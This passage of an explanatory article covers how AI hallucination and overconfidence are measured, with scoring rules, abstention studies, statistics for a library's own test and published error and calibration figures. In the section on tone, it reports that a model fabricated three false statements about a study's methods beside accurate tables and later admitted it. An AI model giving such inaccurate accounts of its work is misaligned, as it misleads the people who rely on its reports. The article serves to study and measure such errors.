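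| Points per 100 questions at *t* = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. But it was still far from cautious, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. At either threshold in the table, a program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero and beat both models.

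These scores are somewhat unfair to the models, which might have abstained more if the questions had stated a penalty for wrong answers. The comparison shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in errors, but not what caused it, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong answers in SimpleQA's answer key, an uneven spread of topics and redundant questions, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. The faults in the original set could easily account for a two-point gap in accuracy, but they are much less likely to explain the gap between error rates of 26% and 75%.

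### Objections to the argument

Abstaining can make a model less useful, since someone who can easily check an answer may prefer a guess to nothing. On the SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no answer more than half the time. How much users lose depends on how often the withheld answers would have been right. o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. If the two models had known the same facts, those extra answers would have been right about 4% of the time, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would have withheld very few correct answers by abstaining.

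A model can also admit uncertainty without refusing to answer. It can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant, or give a less precise answer. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a correct and fairly informative answer about Kalai's birthday.

A harder problem is that penalties may not change what a model does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The researchers scored answers with a rescaled version of the rule above, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. They then trained the model on 504 questions, making replies that scored well more probable. They compared four versions of the training, running each three times. In one comparison, the penalty either followed the threshold stated in the question or stayed fixed at 0.75. None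 of the changes produced a consistent gain.

Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. They compared the selector with a simpler filter based on the answering model's judgement of its answers.

On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per hundred questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with wrong answers almost unchanged at between four and five. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter but scored lower than abstaining every time.

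These results come from one model with extended reasoning switched off and a small training budget, so penalties might work better in the much larger training runs behind ChatGPT. Even so, the results fit a limit of the penalty rule that Terven and colleagues point out. A penalty makes it worthwhile to abstain when an answer is probably wrong, but the model still needs a good estimate of that probability.

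Models sometimes make mistakes about facts that they give correctly elsewhere. These errors are not guesses, because lack of knowledge cannot explain them. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' answers to questions asked alone and as part of a more complex request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly, then fail to give the same date when writing about his life. One wrong answer also made the next more likely.

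If a model has learned a common misconception and assigns it 95% confidence, a confidence threshold of 90% will not stop the model from repeating it. A slip in reasoning can produce equally confident errors. Kalai and colleagues include both kinds of error in their account of pre-training, but their marking rule can prevent an error only if the model has some sign that its answer is doubtful. The rule is therefore best suited to obscure names, dates and titles, about which the model has little information.

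### Evidence from inside models

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of the calculations inside models, which found groups of components involved in recognising names and linked hallucinations to cases in which these components misfire. This suggests that partial knowledge could lead a model to guess. For example, a model might respond to Kalai's name as familiar because it appears on many papers, and so produce a birthday it never learned. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

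Nguyen and colleagues studied when language models answer a question and when they abstain. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed answerable questions with three other kinds: questions with no definite answer, questions with a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

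The *margin* is the highest score of any token that would start an answer minus the highest score of any token that would start an admission of ignorance, measured just before the reply begins. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or admitted ignorance 97.6% of the time.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some internal information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

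To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each one an adjustable control, like a dimmer switch. They trained the controls to separate answerable from unanswerable questions while applying pressure first to turn every component on, and then to turn every component off. The components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those that resisted the pressure. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that pushed it towards abstaining in later ones. On many unanswerable questions, the later push was too weak to cancel the earlier one.

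When the researchers strengthened the components that favoured abstaining, the model gave unsupported answers to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. But it also needlessly abstained on 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%, which is the loss of usefulness that critics of abstention worry about. Some unsupported answers remained even when the researchers amplified these components a thousandfold.

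The components that favour answering do more than push the model to answer, however. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, the models gave more answers to questions on which they had previously abstained. The researchers conclude that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

These findings support the idea that a model can have signs that it does not know something and still answer. They do not show that test marking causes the imbalance, because the researchers did not vary how the models were trained. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when someone's birthday is, and ChatGPT does not run on any of the ten models.

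Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small program to decide from these components' signals whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On question sets not used in training, the gain was about half as large, averaging 6.9 percentage points across all the models and 6.3 points on two larger ones. Still, the program improved on the margin in every case, so the models already contained at least some of the information needed for better abstention.

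## Measuring how often answers are wrong

Published error rates for OpenAI's recent models range from 0.8% to 92%. Both figures can be right, because the first is the share of all claims in a set of replies that were wrong, while the second is the share of hard questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT will be wrong in readers' own work, but they can estimate that with a small test of their own.

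### Setting up a test

Suppose a public library is thinking of using ChatGPT at its enquiry desk. It can test ChatGPT on the kinds of questions visitors ask by taking a random sample of last year's enquiries. Questions that staff remember would skew the test, since people tend to remember the strange and difficult ones. If visitors ask mainly about local history and new books, the library should test the two subjects separately, because a single average could hide a large difference between them. Staff should also write down the right answers, with sources, before they read ChatGPT's replies, so that a fluent reply does not sway them.

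The library then has to fix and record the settings: the model, the date, the effort level and whether search was on. It should ask each question in a new chat so that one reply cannot affect the next. OpenAI itself had to revise GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, on 22 September 2026 because it had misconfigured the earlier run. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in factual accuracy was largest at very low reasoning settings, so a comparison at high effort could show a smaller gap.

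The next step is to split each reply into claims. For example, the sentence "The Eiffel Tower, which Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair, is 300 metres tall" contains three claims, about the builder, the occasion and the height. The height is out of date, because the tower was about 300 metres tall when it opened but now reaches 330 metres with its antennas. Graders need a rule for outdated claims before they start.

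Graders also need a rule for splitting a sentence into claims, because the error rate depends on how many claims they count. If one of three claims is wrong, the error rate is 33%. A grader who also counts "the tower exists" and "the 1889 fair took place in 1889" gets one error in five, or 20%, from the same sentence. It is best to leave out claims that only repeat the question or that no model would get wrong.

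Two people should grade the claims separately, without knowing which model or setting produced them, and then settle their disagreements by going back to the sources. Some claims will remain undecided, and the library should report how many. The graders' rate of agreement is easy to misread when errors are rare. If each of them marked 2.5% of the claims false at random, they would still agree about 95% of the time. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

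*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)*

Agreement on 98% of claims corresponds here to a kappa of only 0.59, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Abstentions should be counted separately. If the library asks 56 questions, and ChatGPT says it does not know 6 times and makes errors in 4 of its 50 answers, then it gets 7% of the questions wrong but 8% of its answers are wrong. The two percentages can differ much more on harder questions, as they did for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

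### How many claims to check

Suppose the library checks 100 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance that 100 independent claims would all be right would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, so a rate much above 3% is unlikely. But a rate of 1% would give no errors 37% of the time. Under a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*, the upper limit for the true rate after a test with no errors is about 3 divided by the number of claims, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the library would need about 300 claims without an error.

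Now suppose that the 50 answers contain 200 claims, of which 5 are false. The observed rate is 2.5%. The *Wilson interval*, which works better than the usual textbook formula when errors are few, gives a range for the true rate:

*[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of claims, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 5 errors in 200 claims, the range is 1.1% to 5.7%. If the library repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

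| Errors found | Observed rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 50 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 5 in 200 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| 20 in 800 | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.8% |
| 50 in 2,000 | 2.5% | 1.9% to 3.3% |

Making the range half as wide takes about four times as many claims.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but a mistake early in an answer can lead the model to write later details that match it. Claims from the same answer therefore provide less information than claims from different answers. A standard correction reduces the number of claims to an effective number:

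*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

In this formula *m* is the number of claims per answer, and *ρ* (rho) measures how far errors cluster, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With four claims per answer and a *ρ* of 0.2, the library's 200 claims give as much information as 125 independent ones, and the range widens to about 0.9–7%. If the 200 claims came from 20 answers with ten claims each, they would give only as much information as 71 independent ones, with a range of 0.6–9%. For the same number of claims, checking a few in each of many answers therefore gives a narrower range than checking every claim in a few answers.

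Comparing two models requires checking even more claims. A model that makes 10 errors in 200 claims may be no less accurate than one that makes 5. If both had the same true error rate, a gap of at least five errors would appear about a quarter of the time.

A margin of error accounts only for chance variation. Checking more claims will not correct errors that arise because the questions differ from those visitors ask or because the graders make mistakes.

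### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low claim error rate can go with a high response error rate. If each claim has a probability *c* of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a text with *m* claims contains at least one error is

*1 − (1 − c)^m*

At an error rate of 1% per claim, a text with 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.13% per claim. When errors cluster in the same answers, somewhat fewer answers contain one. In the library's test, two of the five false claims were in the same answer, and 8% of answers had an error, compared with the 9.6% expected if errors were independent.

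OpenAI reports both rates. The AI news site aigazine gave these results for three models from 2025, all since replaced in ChatGPT:

| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In the same table, the size of the improvement depends on which older model is used for comparison and whether claims or answers are counted. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer false claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34% fewer answers with a major error. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%. A report that a new model "hallucinates 40% less" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states both the older model and what was counted.

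Length also affects the response error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released for chat in August 2026 wrote replies averaging 1,514 characters on HealthBench. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, averaged 1,922. If 1% of claims are wrong, shortening an answer by a fifth, from 40 claims to 32, would lower the chance of at least one error from 33% to 28% without making the claims any more accurate. For someone who needs long answers, the claim error rate is therefore more useful, because it can be used to estimate the chance of an error at the length they need.

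### OpenAI's own tests

For the August release, OpenAI tested its models on three sets of prompts chosen because models are likely to hallucinate on them. The main set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second contains anonymized conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where mistakes could do serious harm. A second language model with web access checked the replies for factual errors, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were false and the share of replies with at least one false claim.

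GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which became the default for free users, cut errors by more than 60% on the high-stakes questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

The table shows these results in sequence with OpenAI's other comparisons. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a database of claims and their sources.

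| Newer model | Compared with | Reported change | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% fewer answers with a major error | Modelled on ChatGPT conversations | Calculated from aigazine |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer false claims | High-stakes | Claimer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer false claims | User-flagged | Claimer |
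| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower | All three sets | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" factual errors | User-flagged | OpenAI |

Multiplying the reductions on high-stakes questions, 52.5% and then 60%, is valid only if OpenAI used the same prompts and the same grader both times. If it did, GPT-5.6 Sol would make 19% as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI warns in the August document that changes to its datasets and graders make safety scores from different reports hard to compare, and the same problem could easily affect its hallucination tests.

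The average user should see fewer errors than these tests find. Many people ask ChatGPT to rewrite an email or suggest a title, which involves few or no facts, and the test sets leave out such requests. OpenAI says the tests are meant to be difficult and to track progress, and it expects errors to be much more common on user-flagged prompts than in normal conversations. But a user who asks mainly hard legal questions may not see fewer errors, because the high-stakes set was built from questions like theirs.

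The user-flagged set can also exaggerate progress, because it consists of earlier models' failures and is therefore biased towards new models. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 30 of the errors are on the same questions. The models are equally accurate. But if they are tested only on the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model's error rate will be 100% if it repeats its mistakes, and the second's will be 30%. This bias cannot explain all the progress in August, since GPT-5.6 Sol improved about as much on the other two sets.

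The bias matters more for the GPT-6 models because the main part of the GPT-6 Astra report tests hallucination only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI counted how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The second count excludes any new errors the model makes. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts.

OpenAI again used user-flagged conversations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers the October versions of those models, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two smaller models with methods similar to those used for Astra and that they share Astra's advances in factuality. For GPT-6.2, the clearest figures come from an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, whose test is described below.

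### The effect of web search

Two reports on the GPT-5 models give an idea of how much search helps. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), cites Mashable for OpenAI's average hallucination rates and adds that GPT-5.2's rate fell when it could browse the web. These hallucination rates are well above the response error rates reported by aigazine, although both reports' figures originally come from OpenAI.

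| Model | Rate cited from Mashable | Response error rate in aigazine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57% lower |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% lower |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 47% lower |

Most likely, the higher rates are for models without search and the lower ones for models with it. If so, search removed between a third and a little over half of the faulty answers, but more than one answer in twenty still contained a major error. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 in the first column but worse in the second, so someone who always has search on may choose the wrong model if they rely on a test without it.

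How well search works also depends on the information a model already has. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP" in which the letters clearly stand for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model without this information might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and read unrelated pages.

The library should test ChatGPT with search on if staff will use it that way. It should also note which replies link to sources, because ChatGPT may not search even when it can. Grading replies with and without links separately would show whether the errors come mostly from memory or from misread pages.

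### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers. The test measures AI models' knowledge and their ability to recognise gaps in it. The researchers derived its 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

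The test has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The third measure, the *hallucination rate*, is defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

*wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)*

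The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of its answers were false.

If a model answers 61.6% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 49.8%, it is wrong on 19.1% of all the questions, because the hallucination rate applies only to the 38.4% it didn't answer correctly. On about another 19%, it abstains or is only partly right. Someone who took 49.8% for the share of wrong answers would overestimate the number of errors by a factor of 2.6. The model's net score would be 61.6 − 19.1, or 42.5, close to the 44 with which GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis table in September 2026.

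OpenAI's models had very high hallucination rates until GPT-6. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. If accuracy rose from 58% to 62%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 39 to 19 in every hundred questions. This result comes from questions that OpenAI did not choose, and it supports the company's own finding of substantially fewer errors.

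For the newest models, Artificial Analysis' article on the GPT-6.2 release (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore failed to give the right answer to at least about 21% of the questions. It gave a wrong answer to 59% of those, or at least 12% of all the questions.

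The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may be due to the newer model being somewhat more likely to guess, rather than to a change in the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed *saturated* questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and most models' net scores fell. But removing questions that a model answers correctly hardly affects its hallucination rate. If the model in the example above lost 1,000 questions that it had got right, its accuracy would fall from 61.6% to 53.9%, while its hallucination rate would stay at 49.8%. Only testing both models on the same questions could settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more.

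### Why an accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

A model's accuracy depends mostly on how much it knows, while its hallucination rate depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis table for accuracy, with 57%, but the news site tokenfeed reported that its hallucination rate was 86%. For the earlier GPT-5.4, aigazine reported roughly 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 89%. The table compares them with Claude Fable 5.2, which took the newer and harder version of the test.

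| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 50% | about 89% | about 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The last two figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of questions it answered correctly minus the percentage it answered wrongly, so it answered about 12% wrongly. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right, though the published scores are rounded and the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The most accurate model on the list therefore guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it could not answer, although there were few of them.

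A very low hallucination rate can be equally misleading. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it has only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that answered 5 of 100 questions correctly, got 1 wrong and declined the other 94 would have a rate of about 1% but would be nearly useless at an enquiry desk.

Large models can also have low rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the strongest models on Artificial Analysis' general index, had a rate of 4% at medium effort, so a capable model doesn't have to guess as often as GPT-6.2 does.

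The most useful measure depends on how much harm an error would do. A user who checks every answer will benefit most from high accuracy. For someone who can't check, the share of attempted answers that are wrong is more useful than any of the three published measures, and calculating it requires only the counts of right and wrong answers.

Small gaps in score between models or settings can be due to chance, even with 6,000 questions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its high effort setting and 43 at the next setting up. The margin of error for a net score of that size is about two points either way, so the difference doesn't show which setting is better.

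Like OpenAI's tests, AA-Omniscience is harder than ordinary use. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. It also tests recall, so it is of little use for judging answers based on search results.

### Errors by graders and in answer keys

A grader can mark a true claim as false, or miss a false one. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms distort the measured error rate. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the true claims. The measured error rate will be about 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged claims will be true.

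If the grader's own error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

*true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

In the example, (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) gives 1%, as it should.

A grader with these faults would also make improvements look smaller. If a new model cut the share of false claims by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, the reported rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 1.8% to 1.3%. So the 60% reductions OpenAI reported could be underestimates. Readers cannot correct for this because OpenAI's August report does not state how often its grading model agrees with human graders.

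Web access helps the grader check recent or obscure facts, but if ChatGPT and the grader both find the same mistaken page, the grader will accept the error. The grader may also flag a true statement because the only evidence is in a book or behind a paywall. Running the same grader twice and comparing the results would not reveal either fault.

Tests with fixed answers avoid some of these problems, but the answer key can be wrong, as Haas, Yona and colleagues found with SimpleQA. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of the official answers on AA-Omniscience were wrong, and a model gave the correct answer to each of those questions. The grader would mark all of those replies as errors. This would add 7 percentage points to the hallucination rate of a model with 57% accuracy, but 14 points for a model with 79% accuracy, because the same 3% would be a larger share of the replies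 not marked correct.

Published questions can also end up in models' training data, which would raise scores without making the models more reliable. Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. In October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the two groups. The average net score differed by 0.2 points and the correlation was 0.991, which is good evidence that the models had not gained much from any training on the public questions.

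If the library uses a language model to grade claims, staff should check for grading mistakes by hand. They should recheck every claim the model flags, since there will be few, and a random sample of the claims it passes. Suppose it passes 190 claims and staff recheck 50 without finding an error. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the passed claims could still be false, which is more than the 2.5% the library set out to measure. With only 200 claims, it would be better to have people grade them all.

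## Measuring overconfidence

Users can't tell from an error rate which answers to check. If a model expressed low confidence in all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, users could check the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest. Overconfidence prevents this because wrong answers look as certain as right ones.

### Where confidence shows

A model's confidence shows in the probabilities it assigns to its words, the percentage it states when asked how sure it is, and the tone of its prose. These can differ. For example, a model that gives "July" a probability of 50% may still write "Kalai was born on 3 July" without qualification, and then give its confidence as 90% when asked.

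Word probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In longer answers the probability is split between wordings, so "3 July" and "July 3rd" compete although they mean the same. Terven and colleagues avoided this problem by showing Qwen3-14B a question with a proposed answer and comparing the scores of "True" and "False" as the next token:

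*probability of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of True − score of False))*

If "True" scores two points higher, the probability is 88%. The ChatGPT app does not show these numbers, so they are mostly useful to researchers and developers.

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number need not match other signs of the model's uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined several models and found that one pattern of internal activity tracked whether the answer was right, while another tracked the stated confidence. The two patterns were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical).

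Tone is the only one of the three that reaches every reader without their having to ask, but it is the hardest to measure because testers need people to judge how sure a sentence sounds. It can also be the same for true and false statements. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, combined accurate tables of results with three false statements about how the study worked. Sánchez noticed no obvious difference in tone between them. When he challenged the model, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident, but anyone who checks only the numbers in a report could miss the same kind of error.

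### Testing a stated percentage

To test stated confidence, the tester asks the model to give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, then grades the answers and groups them by stated confidence. For each group, the tester compares the average confidence with the percentage of answers that were correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an easily copied prompt that asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 100 defined as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among four options.

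*Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

*ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|*

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

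Lower values are better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81. The Brier score is the average of these errors, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the model had stated 70% each time, the score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 gap between confidence and accuracy.

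The remaining 0.21 comes from giving every answer the same number. To do better, a model has to separate its good answers from its bad ones, as in the last row of this table.

| Stated confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score | Ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 answers | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 answers | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 answers, 40% for 40 | 54 + 16 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

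The second and third rows both have a perfect ECE, but only the third would help someone decide which answers to check. The last column measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

ECE has other weaknesses. It depends on how the tester groups the answers, and it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so it is best to report the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy as well. Chance also inflates ECE, especially when groups are small. A perfectly calibrated model that states 70% confidence would still show a gap of nearly 4 points on average in a group of 100 answers, and about 8 points in a group of 20.

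Some benchmarks use a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root (*TCSAlgBench*, 2026). This gives large gaps more weight. If half the answers have no gap and half have a gap of 40 points, the ECE is 20 points but the root-mean-square error is about 28, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

None of these measures counts hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was wrong every time would have no calibration error if it always stated 0% confidence.

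### Results on hard and easy questions

*ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) tested ChatGPT in May 2023 on 300 tweets to classify by sentiment and 300 common-sense questions in each of five languages. ChatGPT never stated a confidence below 50%. On the English common-sense questions, its stated confidence averaged 85%, but it got 70% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 15 percentage points across tasks and languages. Ignoring the less confident answers hardly improved accuracy, which stayed level on the common-sense questions until the confidence cut-off reached about 75%.

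That version of ChatGPT is no longer available. Researchers have mostly tested later models on harder questions, especially *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. When the test was new, models' stated confidence had almost no relation to whether their answers were correct. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported these scores, with calibration error measured as a root mean square.

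| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

o3 looks like a great improvement until one reads the last column. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100, and o3's own numbers did no better than that. It had spread its confidence more widely, which lowers the error on a test where most answers are wrong, but answers with high confidence were not visibly more likely to be right.

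Calibration errors have fallen since. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, the top-ten models that have a listed calibration error range from 20 to 57, while models with less than 10% accuracy range from 69 to 89. GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% right with an error of 49, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that keeps stating 93% confidence will have a lower calibration error as it gets more questions right. The leading model had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, about the error it would have if it stated 94% confidence on every question. The second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, so it must have stated much lower confidence.

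The test also exaggerates overconfidence. Its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, and an outside investigation in 2025 suggested that around 30% of the official answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is marked incorrect and so appears overconfident.

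Overconfidence can disappear or even reverse on easier questions. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including o3 and GPT-4o. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school entrance exams, but underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, where they did well.

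Psychologists call this the *hard–easy effect* and find it in people too. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes too little with difficulty. Michael and colleagues tested this by prompting the models for a guess at a person's age at death, given their sex and current age, and for the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the stated chance averaged 34%, while the true figure was under 10%.

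GPT-5.6 Sol, which left paid chats in October 2026, shows the same pattern in Sánchez's tests. When it read values off charts, its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time, which is excellent calibration. Sánchez then asked it 41 harder questions about a made-up collection of finance and insurance documents, running each three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, it stated 90% to 100% confidence in every answer. The average was 98.5%, almost the same as on the chart task, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Even if the three runs of each question count as one, the 95% range for its accuracy is about 69–91%, so chance does not explain the gap between confidence and accuracy.

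In a second condition, the folder also contained irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 26 wrong answers out of 123, 22 of them with a confidence of 90% or more. Checking only its five answers below 90% would have caught the other four errors. Fable 5's confidence varied more, and checking its 37 answers below 90% would have caught 14 of its 23 errors.

These figures probably overstate the gap. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but a provisional regrading lowered that to about 50%.

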